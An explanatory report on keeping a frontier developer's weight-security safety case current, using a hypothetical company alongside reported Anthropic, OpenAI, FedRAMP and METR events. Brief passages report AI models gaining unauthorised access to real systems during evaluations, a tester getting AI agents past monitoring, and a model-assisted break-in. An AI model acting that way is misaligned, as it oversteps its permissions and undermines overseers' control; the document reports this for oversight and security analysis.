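| 20 August | Larkfield finishes a more capable model | Other attackers | A new assessment of who wants the model and what harm it could do |
| 4 October | A researcher announces a zero-day in the login software | Controls | An update, a new test, and a search for earlier break-ins |

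If Larkfield does nothing about these events, all five sub-claims will have lost their support by 4 October. Anyone who asks for the latest audit will still get the clean report from March. If the next report also takes ten weeks, they will keep getting the same report until March 2028, when its evidence will be more than 14 months old.

A claim can lose its support and still be true. The top claim names two data centres, so it could still be true after Larkfield opens the third, but it no longer covers every copy of the weights. The 1 percent limit may also be too high for the new model, because Larkfield derived it from the harm the first model could do. A more dangerous model might need a limit of 0.1 percent.

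The higher quotas weaken the security claim more directly. An attacker who controlled all 50 researchers' accounts could now take a tenth of the model in six days instead of two months. If Larkfield's table of attack vectors relies on staff responding within two weeks, the sub-claim about vectors is now false.

The flaw in the login software was there all along, so the sub-claim about controls was already false in January, when the evidence for it looked best. Installing the update protects the weights only from then on. Larkfield also has to find out whether anyone used the flaw earlier, and it may not have kept the logs it needs.

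Real reports have the same delay. Anthropic published its second risk report on 14 August, and according to The Next Web, it covers the period to 15 July. Anthropic expects to publish these reports every three to six months, so with a similar delay each time, readers could be relying on information up to seven months old. The blogger thezvi says in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that a month's delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long.

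### How long a failure goes unnoticed

Checking a control more often shortens the time it stays broken after a failure. Suppose Larkfield checks a control at regular intervals of length *I*, and the control is equally likely to fail at any moment between two checks. On average, the failure then goes unnoticed for *I*/2. If the repair takes time *R*, the average exposure is *I*/2 + *R*.

The last column of the table assumes that two of Larkfield's controls fail each year and that repairs are immediate.

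| Interval between checks | Average time unnoticed | Longest time unnoticed | Total exposure from two failures a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 6 months | 1 year | 12 months |
| Three months | 6.5 weeks | 3 months | 3 months |
| Seven days | 3.5 days | 7 days | 7 days |
| Three days | 36 hours | 3 days | 3 days |
| One hour | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 1 hour |

If Larkfield checks its controls once a year, it should expect one of them to be broken at any given moment. Checking every hour reduces the time it has a broken control to about an hour a year.

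Whether an hour is short enough depends on what a thief could do in that time. If the egress limit fails and the network can carry 1 gigabit a second, a thief could take a tenth of Larkfield's model in 13 minutes. An hourly check could easily come too late, so Larkfield needs an alarm that works immediately, or a hardware limit that software can't change. If two-party approval fails but the egress limit holds, a thief would still need weeks or months, so a daily check is probably enough. Larkfield should therefore work out how long a theft would take if each control failed, and make sure it can notice and repair the failure in less time than that.

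Clymer and colleagues use a one-month response time in their misuse case, but they call it an arbitrary placeholder for a developer's own conservative estimate. Larkfield can replace it with a measurement by deliberately breaking a control and timing the repair.

The averages apply only if controls fail at random. An insider who knows the schedule could disable a control just after a check and have until the next one to work. Larkfield could prevent this by running its weekly check at unpredictable times. If it still ran one check a week on average, but the chance of a check was the same every hour, random failures would last seven days on average instead of three and a half, but the insider could no longer count on having a week. Since automated checks cost very little, Larkfield could run them daily on average, which would cut the average random failure to one day and give the insider less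 time on average, still without a predictable schedule.

### Continuous assurance

Continuous assurance means repeated, largely automated checking that the evidence behind a claim still holds. The most developed example is FedRAMP 20x, a new version of the US government's programme for approving cloud services. Teuscher (2025), who took part in the pilot, explains in *Automating the RMF* that FedRAMP's manual, point-in-time assessments had struggled to keep up with how quickly cloud companies change their software.

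FedRAMP 20x replaces the long list of NIST controls with Key Security Indicators, which providers must support with machine-readable evidence. FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* requires a provider to state which systems and staff each indicator covers, which checks it makes by machine and by hand, and how often it makes them. Under the pilot rules in FedRAMP's *Persistent Validation and Assessment*, providers complete machine checks at least every seven or three days, depending on the level of approval, and other checks every three months. By the formula above, a failure that a machine can detect would last a day and a half to three and a half days on average, and one that only a person can detect would last more than six weeks.

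The rules also require the assessor to examine the process that produces the evidence, including whether it covers every system the provider has listed. The assessor can't rely on screenshots to show that a control works. If the checking process fails, the provider has to treat the failure as a security vulnerability. FedRAMP adds that automatically producing and reviewing documents isn't enough. For example, a program that prints Larkfield's access policy every night wouldn't show that anyone follows it.

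The evidence that continuous validation works well is only modest so far. FedRAMP found that providers could build automated checks into their existing tools, and that clear criteria for failure made reviews much faster. But the second pilot received only 14 qualifying submissions, according to *FedRAMP 20x Accelerates Continuous Validation*, an article by the security company Bright Defense. These results show that cloud companies can supply evidence from automated checks, but not that they suffer fewer thefts.

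FedRAMP's indicators concern the security of a cloud service in general. A dynamic safety case connects measurements to the claims they support, so a bad reading shows which part of the argument may no longer hold. In Denney and Pai's version, each indicator has a metric, a threshold, and a period or number of events over which to measure it. For an aircraft that steers itself along the runway, for example, they set a limit of one sideways runway departure per million taxi operations. They link each indicator to a claim, an assumption or a protective barrier, and use the measurements to revise the estimated risk.

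Larkfield can't copy the runway indicator directly, because it might never learn of a theft. It has to measure its defences instead.

| Sub-claim | What sets off an alarm | Frequency | Events that force a review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | The scan finds an unregistered copy, or less than 95 percent of the hidden dummy copies | Weekly | A new site or storage system |
| Vectors | A trial transfer exceeds the egress limit | Continuous | A new attack method, or an AI model that makes an old one easier |
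| Controls | A test login succeeds without a security key | Hourly | A newly announced flaw; a change of administrators |
| Suppliers | The provider's settings differ from the agreed ones | Daily | A new partner; a breach at a supplier |
| Other attackers | No machine check | None | A new model; a government warning |

Each piece of evidence should also have an expiry date. Larkfield might decide that a test by an outside team is valid for six months and the assessment of foreign states for three. After that date, the sub-claim counts as unsupported until someone renews the evidence. This makes Larkfield responsible for showing that nothing important has changed, rather than leaving a reviewer who doubts old evidence to show that something has.

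If Larkfield had used this system in 2027, it would have had to review the third data centre before sending any weights there. The trial transfer would have exposed the higher quotas almost immediately, and the new model would have triggered a fresh assessment. The system would not have revealed the flaw in the login software before 4 October, since no test looked for it, but it could have made the response faster.

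A security review is much more useful if it can delay a release. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Anthropic postponed its newest model in November to develop new protections. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he could delay the model further if he was not satisfied with progress by January. This is good evidence that the company is willing to delay a release. Larkfield should decide in advance which failures will delay a release, because its staff will find it harder to be strict when a launch is a week away.

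Incidents at other companies belong on the list too. In July 2026 a disclosure by OpenAI prompted Anthropic to investigate its own evaluations, and Anthropic found three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. A letter from the office of US Representative Casar refers to a review of 141,006 runs. One incident dated from April, so it had gone unnoticed for about three months. These events did not involve the theft of weights, but they show that a competitor's disclosure can lead a developer to find a problem its own checks have missed.

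### When the monitoring fails too

Automated checks can fail together with the control they are meant to check. For example, for eleven months one setting at Anthropic turned off both the biological weapons filters on its contractors' platforms and the record of anything those filters would have caught. The Next Web reports that about 133 million exchanges had taken place without the filters by the time Anthropic found the problem.

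Checking the settings more often might not have helped. The filters had been off on these platforms since Anthropic first deployed models with them, so a program that compared each day's settings with the previous day's would have found no change. Checking every system on a list could also have missed the problem if the list was incomplete. Anthropic now says that its February 2026 risk report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". It has since raised its assessment of the biological and chemical risk its models posed in February from "very low" to "low". The original rating was already wrong when Anthropic published it, because the gap was open by then, so an expiry date would not have corrected it.

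An alarm that went off when flags stopped appearing might have worked. When Anthropic later ran another model over the transcripts it had kept, the model flagged 1,197 as high risk, or about 25 a week. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from red-teaming. The original filters might have flagged a different number, but a platform with this much traffic and regular red-teaming should rarely have gone a week without a flag. Larkfield could set a similar alarm on access to its weights. If 50 researchers normally make 20 requests a week and the log suddenly shows none, the log has probably failed.

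Automating the auditor's check on the log is even better, because Larkfield knows what the result should be. Larkfield could make an unauthorised request every hour and check that the system refuses and records it. A separate system, with a different administrator, should raise the alarm if the record doesn't arrive. Larkfield should also keep a second set of raw records that the main settings can't turn off. Anthropic could investigate its eleven-month gap only because it had kept the transcripts.

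Anthropic concluded from the gap that there was "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". That inference is right, and another case in the August report supports it. According to a passage that thezvi quotes, filters meant to keep certain transcripts out of Anthropic's training data had been misconfigured for several generations of models without anyone noticing. A filter that wrongly removes nothing can go unnoticed because a working filter also removes nothing when the data contains no such transcripts.

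Even when the monitoring works, people have to act on its alarms. If Larkfield runs 200 tests an hour and one in 1,000 gives a false alarm, staff will get about five false alarms a day and may start to dismiss real ones. Anthropic describes this happening in a different system, which checks the tasks it uses to train models. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false, so flawed tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. When the company stopped to recheck its production tasks in April, it flagged more than 10 percent of them.

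Like an audit, automated checks can't show whether an approver has taken a bribe. They also can't detect that a foreign government has become interested in the new model. When a dashboard shows every check passing, people may be less likely to ask about these risks. Larkfield has to set a date by which a named person will review these parts of the case, whether or not an alarm has gone off.

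## Who can check the claim, and how much can be made public?

Larkfield's staff can keep the safety case up to date, but they also want to release the model, so an outsider would be a more credible judge. To judge whether a theft would really take two months, the outsider needs to know how low the egress limit is, which programs are exempt from it and how quickly staff respond to an alarm, all of which a thief would also want to know.

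Anthropic's August 2026 risk report redacts its caveats on six of ten controls and doesn't identify the six, which makes it harder for a reader to judge how secure the weights are. Suppose a reader's confidence depends mainly on two controls, such as the egress limits and two-party approval. If any six of the ten are equally likely to have caveats, there is an 87 percent chance that at least one of those two does. The reader also can't tell whether the caveat concerns a few old laptops or half of the company's clusters.

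Anthropic removed an entire appendix from its February report, including the title, so readers can't tell what it covered. The company said only that the removal was for public safety. In August, according to ai.rud.is, it withheld specific weaknesses in its monitoring of AI agents to keep them out of search indexes and training data. This was reasonable, because a model that had learned about the weaknesses might use them.

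The case for secrecy is much stronger for some details than others. Cryptographers have long assumed that an enemy knows how a cipher works and have kept only the key secret. Much of a security programme can also work even when attackers know about it. In 2024, for example, Anthropic announced that it planned to plant fake model weights as traps. A thief who knows about the traps still doesn't know which files are fake, and may hesitate to touch any of them. An unrepaired flaw is different because a thief who reads about it can use it immediately. Many of the redacted caveats may describe such flaws, but if so, the reason for hiding them disappears once Anthropic fixes the flaws.

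### The December 2026 ratings

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 on RAND's scale. According to Faisal, the ratings came from two unnamed people familiar with the matter.

In the article, two former US officials criticised the companies. Brianna Rosen, who served on the White House National Security Council and has studied both companies' security practices, said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the labs could do much more and "should frankly be required to". *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) adds that Neuberger once led intelligence operations at the NSA, and that Rosen wanted the government to share classified threat assessments with the companies.

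Anthropic disputed how the assessments had been characterised, saying RAND had made them without access to the company's internal systems. Reuters could not independently verify the Financial Times report, and neither company immediately responded to its request for comment.

The rating became less precise as other outlets repeated it. ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026), a Hebrew-language news report, puts both companies at the third level or slightly below. The summary above Mehta's article puts them below level 3, while the article says "at or below". The difference matters because "below" means that neither company meets SL3. Readers also can't tell from "at or just below" whether the two companies are equally secure or which SL3 measures they lack.

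Anthropic's objection is a fair criticism of a precise rating, because RAND could hardly have checked from outside whether Anthropic's approval rule has exceptions or whether its egress limits work. But the objection is a weak answer to Rosen, because Anthropic publicly excludes insiders with access, which already shows that it doesn't claim to meet all of SL3. OpenAI has published no similar exclusion, so its rating depends more on evidence that the public hasn't seen.

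### What reviewers can learn from outside

Reviewers without internal access can study a company's published policies, job adverts, past incidents and internet-facing systems, and interview current and former staff. This evidence is sometimes enough to refute a claim. If three former researchers independently describe keeping weights on their laptops, the company was not at SL2 when they worked there. But these reviewers can't search storage for stray copies, compare the approval log with the permission system, or test whether two networks are really separate.

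Outside reviewers can miss real shortfalls and report ones that don't exist. Suppose that half of the developers claiming SL3 actually meet it, and that outside reviewers report a shortfall at 60 percent of the developers that have one and at 20 percent of those that don't, because they can't see some of the controls. A reported shortfall is then correct 75 percent of the time, and a clean result 67 percent of the time. If inside access raised the first rate to 90 percent and lowered the second to 5 percent, a reported shortfall would be correct 95 percent of the time and a clean result 90 percent. A developer that meets SL3 therefore has good reason to let reviewers in. Anthropic could answer the December ratings much more convincingly by giving access to RAND or another reviewer with similar skills.

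Outsiders can be more certain when they break in. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) describes how researchers from Hacktron, a small security firm in India, broke into OpenAI. According to Rao's *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (2026), they did so as part of a bug-hunting programme, in which outsiders look for flaws and report them. The break-in shows that a team much smaller than the ten people RAND allows an OC3 operation could get into some part of OpenAI, but not that the team could have reached the weights. A company at SL3 could suffer the same break-in and still protect its weights if its second layer of security held.

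### Who could do the checking

| Checker | Access | Skill | Independence | Power to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial auditor | Records and staff within the scope the developer chose | Strong on records, weaker on unfamiliar attacks | The developer pays and can hire another firm next year | Signs an opinion, but the full report usually goes only to customers under a confidentiality agreement |
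| Specialist security firm | Whatever the contract allows, including designs and code | Strong on finding ways in | The developer pays, and the firm may want more work | Usually needs the developer's consent |
| Non-profit evaluator | Unredacted reports and internal evidence, by agreement | Strong on the behaviour of AI models, less proven on networks and buildings | Depends on developers for access | Can publish its own conclusions, but not confidential facts |
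| External reviewer under Anthropic's policy | The risk report with very few redactions, and answers to questions | Must know about dangerous AI capabilities; the policy doesn't mention information security | No financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to its staff | Free to criticise, but not to reveal confidential information |
| EU AI Office | Can demand documents and evaluate models | Depends on the specialists it can hire | A public regulator that can impose fines | Has to protect trade secrets and security details |
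| National security agency | Whatever the developer or the law allows, plus its own intelligence | Knows the most about state attackers | No need for the developer's money, but has its own uses for models and software flaws | Very limited, because much of its evidence is classified |

The checkers with the most relevant skills usually aren't free to tell the public what they find. A specialist firm could discover that Larkfield's egress limit doesn't work, but Larkfield would decide whether anyone else heard about it. A national security agency might fail Larkfield's network because it knows that a foreign state has already broken into a similar one, but be unable to give that reason publicly.

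Agencies can also have interests of their own, because the US government is a customer as well as a possible inspector. Anthropic's February report lists special versions of Claude for national security work, which run on Amazon's cloud services for secret and top secret material. An agency that relied on such a model would have good reason to want the weights protected, but it might also be reluctant to publish a finding that delayed the next version.

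OpenAI and Anthropic have already shown that a developer can share sensitive material with a government team. They let US and UK government researchers use their models, classifiers and training data to test how well the safeguards resist attack, CyberScoop reports. Those tests concerned misuse of a model through the company's own service, so they provide no evidence about whether someone could steal the weights.

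The EU AI Office has the strongest legal position of the six, because a developer can't end the relationship by hiring somebody else. Under the European code of practice, developers also send the office an explanation of how their measures meet their security goal. But that explanation may leave out flaws that a hostile tester would find. The office would learn more by asking for the testers' original report or by sending specialists to repeat some of the tests.

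### What METR's reviews show

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are a useful precedent, although they cover misbehaving models and automated research, not weight theft.

The first was a review of a 2025 pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models. Anthropic (2025) gave METR and an internal stress-testing team access to all the redacted text and asked both whether the redactions were appropriate. METR (2025) saw drafts with and without the redactions and obtained further evidence in writing and in conversation. It found the redactions justified on balance.

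In March 2026, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) was again fairly favourable. It found that Anthropic had generally represented the evidence clearly, though more analysis would have helped in some places. METR's next review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), was much more critical. It examined Anthropic's argument that the risk from automated research was very low, and concluded, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion."

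That criticism makes METR's favourable reviews more credible, because readers now know that METR will publish unfavourable ones. The criticism also seems to have had some effect, since METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version of its report. METR published its original review, an updated one, and an appendix on the differences between them. Without the original, readers might have wondered whether Anthropic had persuaded METR to soften its criticism.

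METR (2026) used a different arrangement for its first Frontier Risk Report, which examined the risk that AI agents would intentionally cause harm inside an AI company. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and see non-public evidence. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then decided which non-public evidence it could disclose. They had no editorial control over the public report. If a review of weight security worked the same way, the developer could keep the location of a flaw secret but could not remove the conclusion that its security was inadequate. Readers would still have to trust the reviewer whenever the developer withheld the evidence behind a conclusion.

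METR has also done some work closer to security. One of its staff spent three weeks in February and March 2026 attacking Anthropic's monitoring of AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic has since fixed some of them. This is good evidence that an outsider with access can find problems a developer has missed. But a reviewer who is good at getting an AI agent past a monitor may know little about locks or a cloud provider's staff, so Larkfield would probably need several reviewers.

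### When Anthropic has to invite a reviewer

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has detailed rules for external review but rarely requires it. Under the July 2026 version, Anthropic must arrange a review only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if it crosses the policy's threshold for automating AI research. A report is significantly redacted if a reader of the public version could not meaningfully assess whether to agree with its conclusions.

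Williams and Freund call the capability condition a very high bar. Anthropic said in August that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, which suggests that its models had not met the condition. Until they do, Anthropic can redact every caveat about weight security without having to arrange a review. This is a serious gap, because a criminal group could do great harm with a stolen model that can't automate research. The second condition is also weaker than it looks, because Anthropic's chief executive, its Responsible Scaling Officer, its board or its Long-Term Benefit Trust decides whether a report meets it.

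The trust, whose trustees help govern the company, has been able to request a review since April 2026, even when the policy doesn't require one, but thezvi notes that the trust did not request one for the August report and argues that it should next time.

Once a review begins, the rules are fairly strong. Anthropic must share the report with the reviewer within a week of sending it to the board and the trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days. It can redact only what it must to obey the law or protect its legal rights, so it can't hide a flaw from the reviewer just because the flaw is sensitive. The trust must approve the choice of reviewer. Anthropic admits that no well-established organisations or procedures exist for this work, and calls its approach an experiment.

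The policy's rules on reviewers' expertise don't suit weight security. Reviewers must have significant experience in evaluating what AI models can do and how they tend to behave, but the policy doesn't require any of them to have defended or attacked a network. Anthropic may divide a report among reviewers with different expertise, so it could send the appendix on weights to a security specialist, but it doesn't have to. The policy also provides for a third-party review of Anthropic's compliance about once a year. That review covers only whether the company followed its procedures, so Anthropic could get a perfect result even if someone had stolen the weights that year.

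Employees are another check. At least 200 of them see the complete report, and staff can anonymously report suspected breaches of the policy. But Anthropic chose and pays its employees, so they are much less independent than an outside reviewer.

The number of employees also weakens the argument that reviewers should be kept out because every extra reader might leak the flaws. If each reader has a 0.1 percent chance of being compromised in a year, as Larkfield assumed for its researchers, the chance that at least one reader is compromised is 18.1 percent with 200 employees and 18.4 percent with three outside reviewers added. The increase could be larger if the reviewers kept the report on poorly protected computers, but Anthropic could prevent that risk by having them read it at its offices.

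The Next Web reports that Anthropic also tried using a model as a reviewer. It gave an instance of Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the August draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted anything. After 24 minutes, Claude objected that Anthropic had redacted an entire incident that was important for judging its models' alignment, and said an abstracted version could have been published. Anthropic published the criticism. The exercise shows that an AI reviewer with wide access can find questionable redactions quickly. But Claude was assessing a company that had trained it and chosen what it could see, so its approval would have been weak evidence.

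### Keeping the flaws private without hiding the result

Larkfield could write a full safety case for a small group of vetted reviewers and a shorter one for the public. The public version would describe what the company tested and what happened, but leave out how its systems are configured.

| Subject | What Larkfield publishes | What only the reviewers see |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Attackers, dates, and the number and type of sites | Exact locations and the names of machines |
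| People | How many people in each group can reach the weights | Who they are |
| Egress limits | The shortest time in which a thief could take a tenth of the model | The limit on each route and any exemptions |
| Monitoring | The number of trial transfers and a minimum detection rate | Alarm settings and the kinds of transfer that escaped |
| Adversarial tests | The testers' numbers, time and starting access, and whether they reached the dummy file | Their route, until Larkfield has closed it |
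| Known flaws | How many remain open, and for how long | What and where they are |

A thief would learn something from the public column. If Larkfield published an exact detection rate for each speed of transfer, the thief could choose the safest speed. The minimum rate across all speeds gives away much less, and readers can still put it into the formula for the chance of an unnoticed theft. Larkfield can also delay publishing bad results. If testers steal the dummy file in March, Larkfield might close the route they used by May and publish the result in June. It should set a deadline for publication in advance, because otherwise a flaw that is expensive to repair could stay secret for years.

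Readers still need someone to confirm that the private column doesn't contradict the public one. A reviewer could do this in a short signed statement about the redactions. For six redacted caveats like Anthropic's, it might read: "None of these caveats leaves a system that holds weights without the relevant control, and together they do not change my conclusion about the overall risk." Readers would then know most of what they need without learning which six controls have caveats.

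Such a statement has to address whether the redactions are material, which is different from whether they are justified. Suppose one of Larkfield's caveats is that the egress limit doesn't apply to backups. Larkfield has an excellent reason to hide this, so a reviewer could truthfully call the redaction justified, as METR did with the redactions in 2025. But the caveat would make the published estimate of two months wrong.

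Anthropic asks reviewers about both, but its question about materiality is too narrow because it covers only whether a redaction is material to the reviewer's substantive disagreements with the report. A reviewer who agrees with Anthropic after reading the full report has no such disagreements, even if the public version gives readers little reason to agree. Larkfield should instead ask whether someone who had read only the public version would change their mind after reading the rest.

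If the reviewer refuses to sign, thieves learn that a serious weakness exists, though not where it is. Larkfield should therefore have a short period to repair the problem before the reviewer publishes. After that, the reviewer should be free to say that the redactions are material, even if Larkfield objects, because a reviewer who can publish only favorable findings provides little more assurance than Larkfield's own summary.

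Larkfield can also publish a hash of the full safety case with the summary, which makes it harder to rewrite the private version unnoticed. The hash reveals nothing useful about the contents. But if someone stole the weights a year later, a regulator could obtain the full document, compute its hash and compare it with the published one to check that Larkfield had not added missing caveats after the theft.
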